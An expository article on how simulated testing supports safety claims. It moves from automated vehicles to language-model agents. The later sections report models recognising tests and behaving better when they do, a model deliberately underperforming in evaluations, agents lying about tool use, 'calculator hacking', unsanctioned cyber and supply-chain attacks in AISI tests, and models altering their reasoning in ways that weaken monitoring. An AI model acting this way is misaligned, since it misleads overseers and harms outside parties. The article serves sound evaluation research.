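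The engineers also have to think of a suitable scale for each way the vehicle can fail. Near misses therefore give good evidence about failures that build up gradually, but little about failures that happen without warning.

### Recording how often scenarios occur

Accident records and ordinary traffic recordings are better suited to correcting the exposure gap, which comes from simulating scenarios at the wrong frequencies. That gap does not depend on how the automated vehicle behaves, so any vehicle with a camera can collect the data.

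Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) argue in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* that simulation can remove the need to encounter a known rare event on the road, but cannot identify which rare events matter. They conclude that simulation does not reduce the number of road miles needed to observe such events, although it does allow vehicles without automation to drive many of those miles.

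In the running example, the company needs to know how often a child runs out between parked cars in low sun. If this happens once in 10,000 trips, a million recorded trips would contain about 100 cases, enough to estimate the frequency with a standard error of about 10%. A fleet of 500 ordinary vans, each making ten trips a day, could record a million trips in 200 days. But an event that never appears in those recordings could still occur on up to three trips per million. If the automated vehicle failed every time, that event alone could produce up to three times as many failures as the limit allows.

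The failure rate of driving software in simulation can depend heavily on the simulated traffic around it. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) describes a test of one driving model in two simulated environments, with 5 million runs of 400 metres in each. The model had no accidents in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator designed to be accident-free. It had 276 accidents, or 5.5 per 100,000 runs, in an environment built to reproduce the statistics of natural driving.

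In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) set a stricter standard for such environments, in which simulated traffic should produce dangerous situations at realistic frequencies as well as realistic ordinary driving. Their NeuralNDE system learns from recorded paths how road users react to one another, and two further components refine how it generates dangerous events.

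*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a later simulator that uses accident records directly. Its simulated drivers sometimes make errors, mainly through inattention. The developers adjusted the probabilities of these errors until the rate, types and locations of simulated crashes matched five years of crash data from Michigan.

Such an adjustment corrects part of the exposure gap, since an automated vehicle in this simulator meets careless drivers about as often as crash records suggest. But because the developers tuned the simulator to the crash data, an independent test would require them to predict crashes at places or times whose records they had not used. Different combinations of driver errors could also produce the same crash statistics but expose an automated vehicle to different situations.

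### Testing whether synthetic crashes resemble real ones

A simulation can match real crash counts even if the events before its crashes are unrealistic. *Practical validation of synthetic pre-crash scenarios* (Wu, Sander and colleagues, 2026) presents a Bayesian test for checking those events. The test requires positive evidence that any difference between the simulated and real events is too small to matter. An ordinary significance test only looks for a difference, and with few data it may miss even a large one.

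They divide the reference crashes into five equal groups according to some quantity, such as the injury risk, and compare each group's share with its share of the synthetic crashes. Groups in which an automatic emergency brake would leave a high injury risk count for more. The synthetic set passes if two measures stay within fixed tolerances with 95% probability:

θ = the largest weighted relative difference in any group (tolerance 10%)

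Θ = the sum of the weighted absolute differences (tolerance 5 percentage points)

For rear-end crashes, the test used injury risk, the last moment when braking could have prevented the crash, and the hardest braking by each of the two cars.

A German database of 866 reconstructed crashes failed. It contains only crashes with injuries, so severe crashes are overrepresented, and θ for injury risk was between 0.48 and 0.58. After the team reweighted the crashes to match the reference distribution of injury risk, the database passed on all four quantities. It passed on injury risk as expected, but the reweighting also corrected two other quantities that had failed.

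A third set contained 7,888 crashes from 10 million simulated runs of a human driver model that BMW and partners developed. This set failed on all four quantities, although the last possible braking moment met one of the two criteria. Wu and colleagues caution that 2,000 runs per starting situation may have been too few, so the failure does not prove that the driver model is wrong.

The reference set was a sample of 200 crashes from a model fitted to real data, because no complete record of real crashes exists. The test compares what crashes look like but not how often they happen. It can also miss rare types because it uses only five groups. If the synthetic set lacked a type that makes up 1% of crashes, one group's share would shrink by about 4%, well within the tolerance for a group of standard weight.

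### Where people crash and where machines fail

A company with perfect records of human accidents could replay them in simulation with its own vehicle in place of the human driver and count how many the vehicle avoids. When Wu and colleagues added the emergency brake to their 200 reference crashes, 41 of the crashes still happened.

This yields only part of the real failure rate:

p_R = (human accidents that the vehicle would also have) + (accidents that only the vehicle would have)

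If human van drivers have 2 serious accidents per million trips and the automated vehicle avoids 80% of them, 0.4 per million remain. To keep its total to 1 per million, the vehicle can then have at most 0.6 per million in situations where a human would have driven on safely. Records of human driving don't contain these accidents, so without further assumptions, the company needs about 5 million trips without one to show that the rate is within that limit.

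Some evidence suggests that the second part matters. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a study in which over 90% of automated vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They argue that learned driving software can fail during routine driving and that testing should not focus mainly on rare situations.

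Records from other automated fleets are a closer match, especially if the vehicles share sensors or software. Records from an earlier version of the same vehicle are the closest. But the company still has to justify its belief that the new version is at least as safe, and Bayesian statistics can show how much that belief should add to confidence in its safety.

### How much testing a prior belief can save

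An observer with prior confidence needs less testing, as Littlewood and Strigini's formula showed. But a Bayesian calculation usually requires a complete prior distribution, which covers every possible failure rate. An assessor might say, "I am 90% sure that the rate is below this target", but few could justify a whole distribution, and its details can determine the result when no failures have been observed.

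Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the one statement. It considers every prior distribution compatible with the statement and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved a theorem that covers tests with and without failures. Let θ now be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, the engineering target. After n trips without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p, for any p above ε, is at least

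θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The most pessimistic prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε, the worst value that meets the target, and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above p, the unacceptable value that is hardest to detect.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's example, in which the classical method takes 275 million miles without a death to show that a vehicle is no worse than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

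The delivery company could use its simulated rate of 0.2 per million trips as the target:

| Prior confidence that p_R is at most 0.2 per million | Clean trips needed for 95% confidence in a limit of one per million |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 million |
| 50% | 3.7 million |
| 80% | 1.9 million |
| 90% | 0.93 million |
| 95% | none |

The belief reduces the driving needed below the usual 3 million trips only if the prior confidence is above about 63%. The 95% also has a different meaning in each method. In the classical method, a vehicle just above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. In the Bayesian method, the assessor ends up at least 95% sure that the tested vehicle meets the limit.

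A single failure can eliminate the reduction in required trips. The theorem then needs a lower bound on the failure rate, since no vehicle is perfect, and the company might choose 0.001 per million trips. Under the most pessimistic prior, a vehicle that meets the target fails at this tiny rate, so an observed failure almost certainly comes from a vehicle that misses the target. With 90% prior confidence and one failure, the company needs about 7.7 million trips, compared with 4.7 million for direct testing.

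Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides when a vehicle must intervene. Such software can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. If the assessor sets a lower bound only on the total failure rate, the most pessimistic prior can assign zero probability to one kind of failure in good software. One observed failure of that kind then reduces confidence to zero, and no amount of further testing can restore it. An assessor who knew that a failure had occurred, but not which kind, could regain confidence. Less detailed records thus lead to a more favourable verdict, which Salako and Muhammad consider dangerous. Setting a separate lower bound for each kind of failure makes it possible to regain confidence.

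Assessors also have to choose a pessimistic prior that matches the quantity they are estimating. The prior that is worst for an upper limit is not the worst for the expected failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other produces optimistic errors. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) separately derives the worst cases for the probability that software will run for a further period without failing.

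### Where the belief comes from

In the table above, the company needs 90% confidence that its vehicle fails no more often in reality than in simulation. Since p_R = p_S + m − a, this is the same as 90% confidence that missed failures are no more common than false alarms. The company can use the theorem to calculate how many trips this confidence saves, but it must establish the confidence some other way.

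Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources of support for the belief, including simulation, verification of safety subsystems and the record of similar systems. Simulation alone cannot justify it, because a simulated trip provides no information about m. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for track records, 90% confidence requires eight earlier vehicles whose real failure rates were all no higher than the simulated ones. Long commercial service might establish those rates without extra test driving.

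The most promising source of confidence is a simple safety subsystem, such as an emergency stop that works without learned components. It can be small enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods, so confidence in it would come from its design, though it would still have to detect the danger. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that nobody can expect the driving software as a whole to be free of faults, because that software relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task.

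Experience with an earlier version saves driving only if the assessor is almost certain the new version is no worse. In the example with human fatality rates, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the 90% belief about the target applied only to the old version.

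In their 2025 work on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues suggest treating the simulator in a similar way. They begin with a formal measure of agreement, risk estimation fidelity. A simulator achieves it for a tolerance ε and an error probability α if

P(|simulated estimate − real estimate| < ε) > 1 − α

Their example compared near misses in 500 road scenarios and 2,000 simulated ones. The probability that the real and simulated rates agreed within 2 percentage points was 83%, short of the required 95%. Doubling the number of simulations raised it to 91%. An improved simulator, which produced 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, just met the requirement. The team then ran 50,000 simulated scenarios, which gave a 95% interval of 2.7% to 3.0% for the simulated rate. The interval for the real rate, based on the 500 road scenarios, was still about 1.8% to 5.0%.

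When failures are rare, agreement between simulated and real failure rates is easy to achieve and is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. If 10,000 real trips and 10,000 simulated trips all pass without a serious failure, both estimated rates are zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small real sample can "certify" an inaccurate simulator this way. They write that evidence about the physical models and the quality of development has to supplement the counts, and they leave the Bayesian method for combining them to future work.

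If that method produced, say, 95% confidence that the real vehicle is no worse than the simulated one, the company could apply the theorem for old and new versions, treating the simulated vehicle as the old version. The theorem's most pessimistic prior then includes a case in which the simulated vehicle hardly ever fails and the real one is just above the limit. This is world B from the two-worlds proof, and its prior probability is the assessor's remaining 5% of doubt. Clean simulated trips cannot reduce that doubt, and beyond a certain number they increase it, because a nearly perfect simulated record fits this case better than the case in which both vehicles just meet the target. The company then needs more real trips to meet the target confidence.

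## Simulated tests of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model, such as one that answers customers or writes and runs code, may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. A vehicle's controller, by contrast, runs the same way whether or not the simulation looks realistic to a human.

The developer of a language-model agent can test the actual model, so the simulator only has to supply artificial tasks, simulated users who write messages, and simulated tools such as a web browser or a company database. A scenario is one conversation or task. A failure might be a false claim about completed work or an unauthorised action. Butler and Finelli could count fast tests of pure software as real trials because they assumed realistic inputs, but the inputs are the weak point in simulated tests of a language-model agent.

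### Replaying logged conversations

A replay is the closest equivalent of a paired test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off each logged ChatGPT conversation after a user's message and had a model write a new reply. Other language models then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

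If the same model wrote both the logged reply and the new one, the two form a pair. But before a release, the logs contain only the old model's replies, so there are no real outcomes to compare with the new model's simulated ones. The probability of a missed failure, m, stays unknown until real users talk to the new model.

Some parts of a simulated conversation are hard to pair with real data even after release. The user's next message responds to the logged reply, so we can't tell from the log how the user would have reacted to a different one. Tool calls are harder to pair, because an agent may make hundreds in one task, and each can change what the next one returns. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would solve this, but could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

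Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools an agent used in coding tasks by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator the original records, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed a separate model a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of these aids, the figure was 11.6%. This is good agreement on typical tasks, but it does not show that the simulation is accurate in the rare tasks where an agent does damage.

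### Predicted and observed rates

The team used replays of conversations with GPT-5.2 to predict how often its successor, GPT-5.4, would misbehave. They fixed the final predictions after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The table gives some results per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
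| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, replay's predicted rates were no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. Replay's predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but slightly worse on the average score.

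The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic in its web browser but acts as if it had searched for something. The prediction was about 21 times too low. To find out why, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. These replays use the same scenarios as GPT-5.4's real replies, so any difference between the two is a response gap. The difference between replays on GPT-5.2's conversations and on GPT-5.4's is an exposure gap.

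The exposure gap alone would have caused an error of a factor of at most about 2.5. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations must therefore have produced calculator hacking at most about 4.3 times per 100,000 replies, so the replay missed nearly nine in ten of the real cases. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, since corrected, between the software used for the replays and the software that served real users. They could measure the error only because calculator hacking was common in real use.

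In 700,000 real replies, roughly the number the team searched for new kinds of misbehaviour, calculator hacking would appear about 250 times. A failure that occurs once per million replies would probably not appear. The search could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour with rates above about 29 per million, assuming the team would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. Williams and colleagues also point out that a replay of a million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that happens once in 10 million.

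Outside evaluators usually have no access to private logs, so the team also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private logs.

### When the model recognises a test

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by showing transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from a test or real use. The model classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain most of its answers.

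This shows what a model can detect when asked, which may differ from what it considers while working. The team therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts against its developer's or users' intentions. Such remarks appeared in 27% of runs in one group of alignment tests, 1.2% of runs in another, and 0.018% of real conversations.

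A simple calculation shows how recognition can distort a failure rate. Suppose the model fails with probability f₁ when it takes a scenario for a test and f₀ when it takes it for real. It takes a share t of simulated scenarios and a share r of real ones for tests, whatever the scenario contains. Then

p_S = t f₁ + (1 − t) f₀

p_R = r f₁ + (1 − r) f₀

and subtracting the first from the second gives

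p_R − p_S = (t − r)(f₀ − f₁)

Suppose a model never fails when it judges that it is being tested, but otherwise fails 100 times per million runs. If it makes that judgement in 99.9% of runs in a conventional simulated test, its simulated failure rate is 0.1 per million. If it makes the same judgement in 5% of real runs, its real failure rate is 95 per million. For a replay, the two percentages are almost equal, so the simulated and real failure rates would differ by only about 0.3 per million.

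The replay result depends on the agent being equally likely to recognize the simulation in every scenario. Suppose one task in 100,000 gives the agent access to a password that it should not use, and the imitated tools in those tasks always reveal the simulation. This would raise the overall recognition rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, too little to notice. If the agent misused every such password in reality but none when it recognized the simulation, it would fail 10 times per million real tasks, and the simulation would show none of these failures.

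A wide margin in simulation doesn't show that an agent is safe either, because an agent that recognises a test may stay far from failure in every simulated run. The danger zone that a tester derives from those runs could then be empty even if the agent fails in reality.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may do things it would avoid if it believed the situation was real. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigated four incidents in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. If believing that a situation is simulated makes failures more likely, f₁ is larger than f₀ and the simulation produces false alarms. An assessor who knows only that the model recognises tests therefore can't tell whether the simulated rate is too high or too low.

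There is some evidence that recognising an evaluation affects a model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues' graders judged more often in the alignment tests than in replays that reasoning about the evaluation had influenced the model's decisions. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* describes OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In some of them, the model deliberately underperformed or acted in ways that could undermine the assessment. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The problem may be growing, as thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra.

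None of these findings gives f₀, the rate at which the model fails when it takes the situation for real. The developer would need f₀ to correct a simulated failure rate for the effect of the model recognizing the simulation.

Comparisons between models are also harder to interpret if some models recognise simulations more often than others. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks inside OpenAI. Automated graders raised 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But if Astra recognises more of the simulated tasks than Sol does, and behaves better when it recognises them, its gap between simulation and reality would be larger than Sol's, and part of its advantage would disappear in real use.

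### Two tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published two sets of results in 2026 that seem to let us compare simulation with reality. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had live internet access. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

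On 28 September, AISI published results from fully simulated runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. A supply-chain attack targets software that other people rely on.

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both tests, so it is tempting to subtract its live rate of 2.9% (1 in 35) from its simulated rate of 6.3%. The result, 3.4 percentage points, would not measure the gap between simulation and reality, for several reasons:

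- The live figure counts runs with any unsanctioned action, but the simulated figure counts only completed attacks.
- The tasks differed. In some live runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope.
- The instructions differed too. OpenAI notes that nobody explicitly told the agents in the live runs how they could use the internet. In the simulated test, clearer instructions about scope substantially reduced the number of attacks by Astra, as Financial Express reports.
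- Real people and security staff stopped the most serious live attempt. In a simulation, the tester's model of those people decides whether an attack succeeds.

Even without these differences, a result of one run in 35 is compatible with a true rate between 0.1% and 15%. Comparing the overall figures would be worse, because Mythos 5 accounts for most of the live cases and Astra for most of the simulated ones. AISI also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse for both tests, so neither rate describes the models as the public uses them.

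The live runs may not show how agents behave when they believe a situation is real, because AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. AISI named the agents' recognition of the simulation as the main limitation of the simulated runs.

A proper paired test would keep the model, task, instructions and safeguards the same and replace only the simulated tools with real ones. No responsible evaluator would run an attack on outsiders with real tools. Evaluators can compare harmless steps, such as whether a simulated website gives the same response to a request as the real one, but this tests the tools rather than the agent's decision to attack.

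They can also rebuild a known incident in simulation to see whether other models repeat it. AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable for this, but called detecting new kinds of failure an urgent open question.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large release

A simulated test can also miss a failure because the test is too small. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting what a larger test would show. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has an elicitation probability, the probability that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that appears completely safe in an ordinary test may have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

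The method sorts the queries by elicitation probability, p, and fits a curve to the ten highest values. As with near misses, the curve comes from extreme value theory. Plotting −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the number of queries turns it into a straight line.

In an invented example, the riskiest 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. The number of zeros falls from six to four, or by a third, when the number of queries grows tenfold. On the fitted line, it keeps falling by a third:

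| Number of queries | Expected highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

Testing one answer to each of 1,000 queries would very probably show no failures, but according to the forecast, some queries fail quite often.

Jones and colleagues tried this with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and the base models behind them. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including tests with only 100 queries, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler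 curve fitted to all the queries.

The main limitation for measuring the gap between simulation and reality is that a language model wrote all the queries. The "deployment" of 90,000 queries came from the same source as the test, an assumption Jones and colleagues acknowledge. The method therefore predicts the results of a larger simulated test, but it does not measure how real users' queries differ or how the model behaves with real tools. A failure that only an unusual phrase triggers may also be missing from the ten highest values.

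Using replayed conversations as the queries would bring the forecast closer to actual use, but the developer would still have to assume that the replay reproduces the rare failures.

### Plenty of data after release

Premise 4 still holds once a popular model is in use, but the real trials it requires are no longer scarce. At a billion uses a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens a thousand times a day, and the model reaches the delivery company's 3 million trials in just over four minutes.

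Nobody knows which of the billion uses were failures. Suppose an automated monitor detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of all other uses. Each day it would flag 900 real failures and about a million harmless conversations. To estimate the rate of detected failures to within about 10%, people would have to check about 111,000 flags, which is about a year's work for one person at one minute per flag.

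The failures that the monitor misses are much harder to count. To show that they add at most 0.5 per million, people would have to check 6 million randomly chosen unflagged conversations and find no failure, which would take one person more than 50 years. The monitor now corresponds to the simulator in the original argument, and a careful human check corresponds to a real trial.

Known incidents provide only limited evidence about how much a monitor misses. To find further incidents, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, finding all four would show with 95% confidence only that the search detects more than 47% of them.

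*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using users' responses to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for. This works best for failures that users notice, such as a wrong answer. A user who believes a false claim about finished work may have no reason to object.

Many monitors also read the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative. OpenAI asked models to alter their reasoning in specified ways. Financial Express reports that, for reasoning of a certain length, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

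Data from one model are also less informative about the next. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one model than between successive models, possibly because OpenAI changed the instructions that accompany every conversation. Logs from the old model can supply realistic scenarios to replay with the new one, but they contain real outcomes only for the old model.

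A developer could collect real outcomes gradually by giving the new model 0.1% of the traffic, or a million uses a day. If the developer could detect every failure and saw none in three days, it could claim a rate of at most one per million. At a true rate of one per million, about three users would experience the failure in that time. That may be acceptable for a wrong answer or a false claim about a web search. For a failure so severe that it must not happen even once, the developer needs the evidence before the first real use, when it has only simulated outcomes for the new model.
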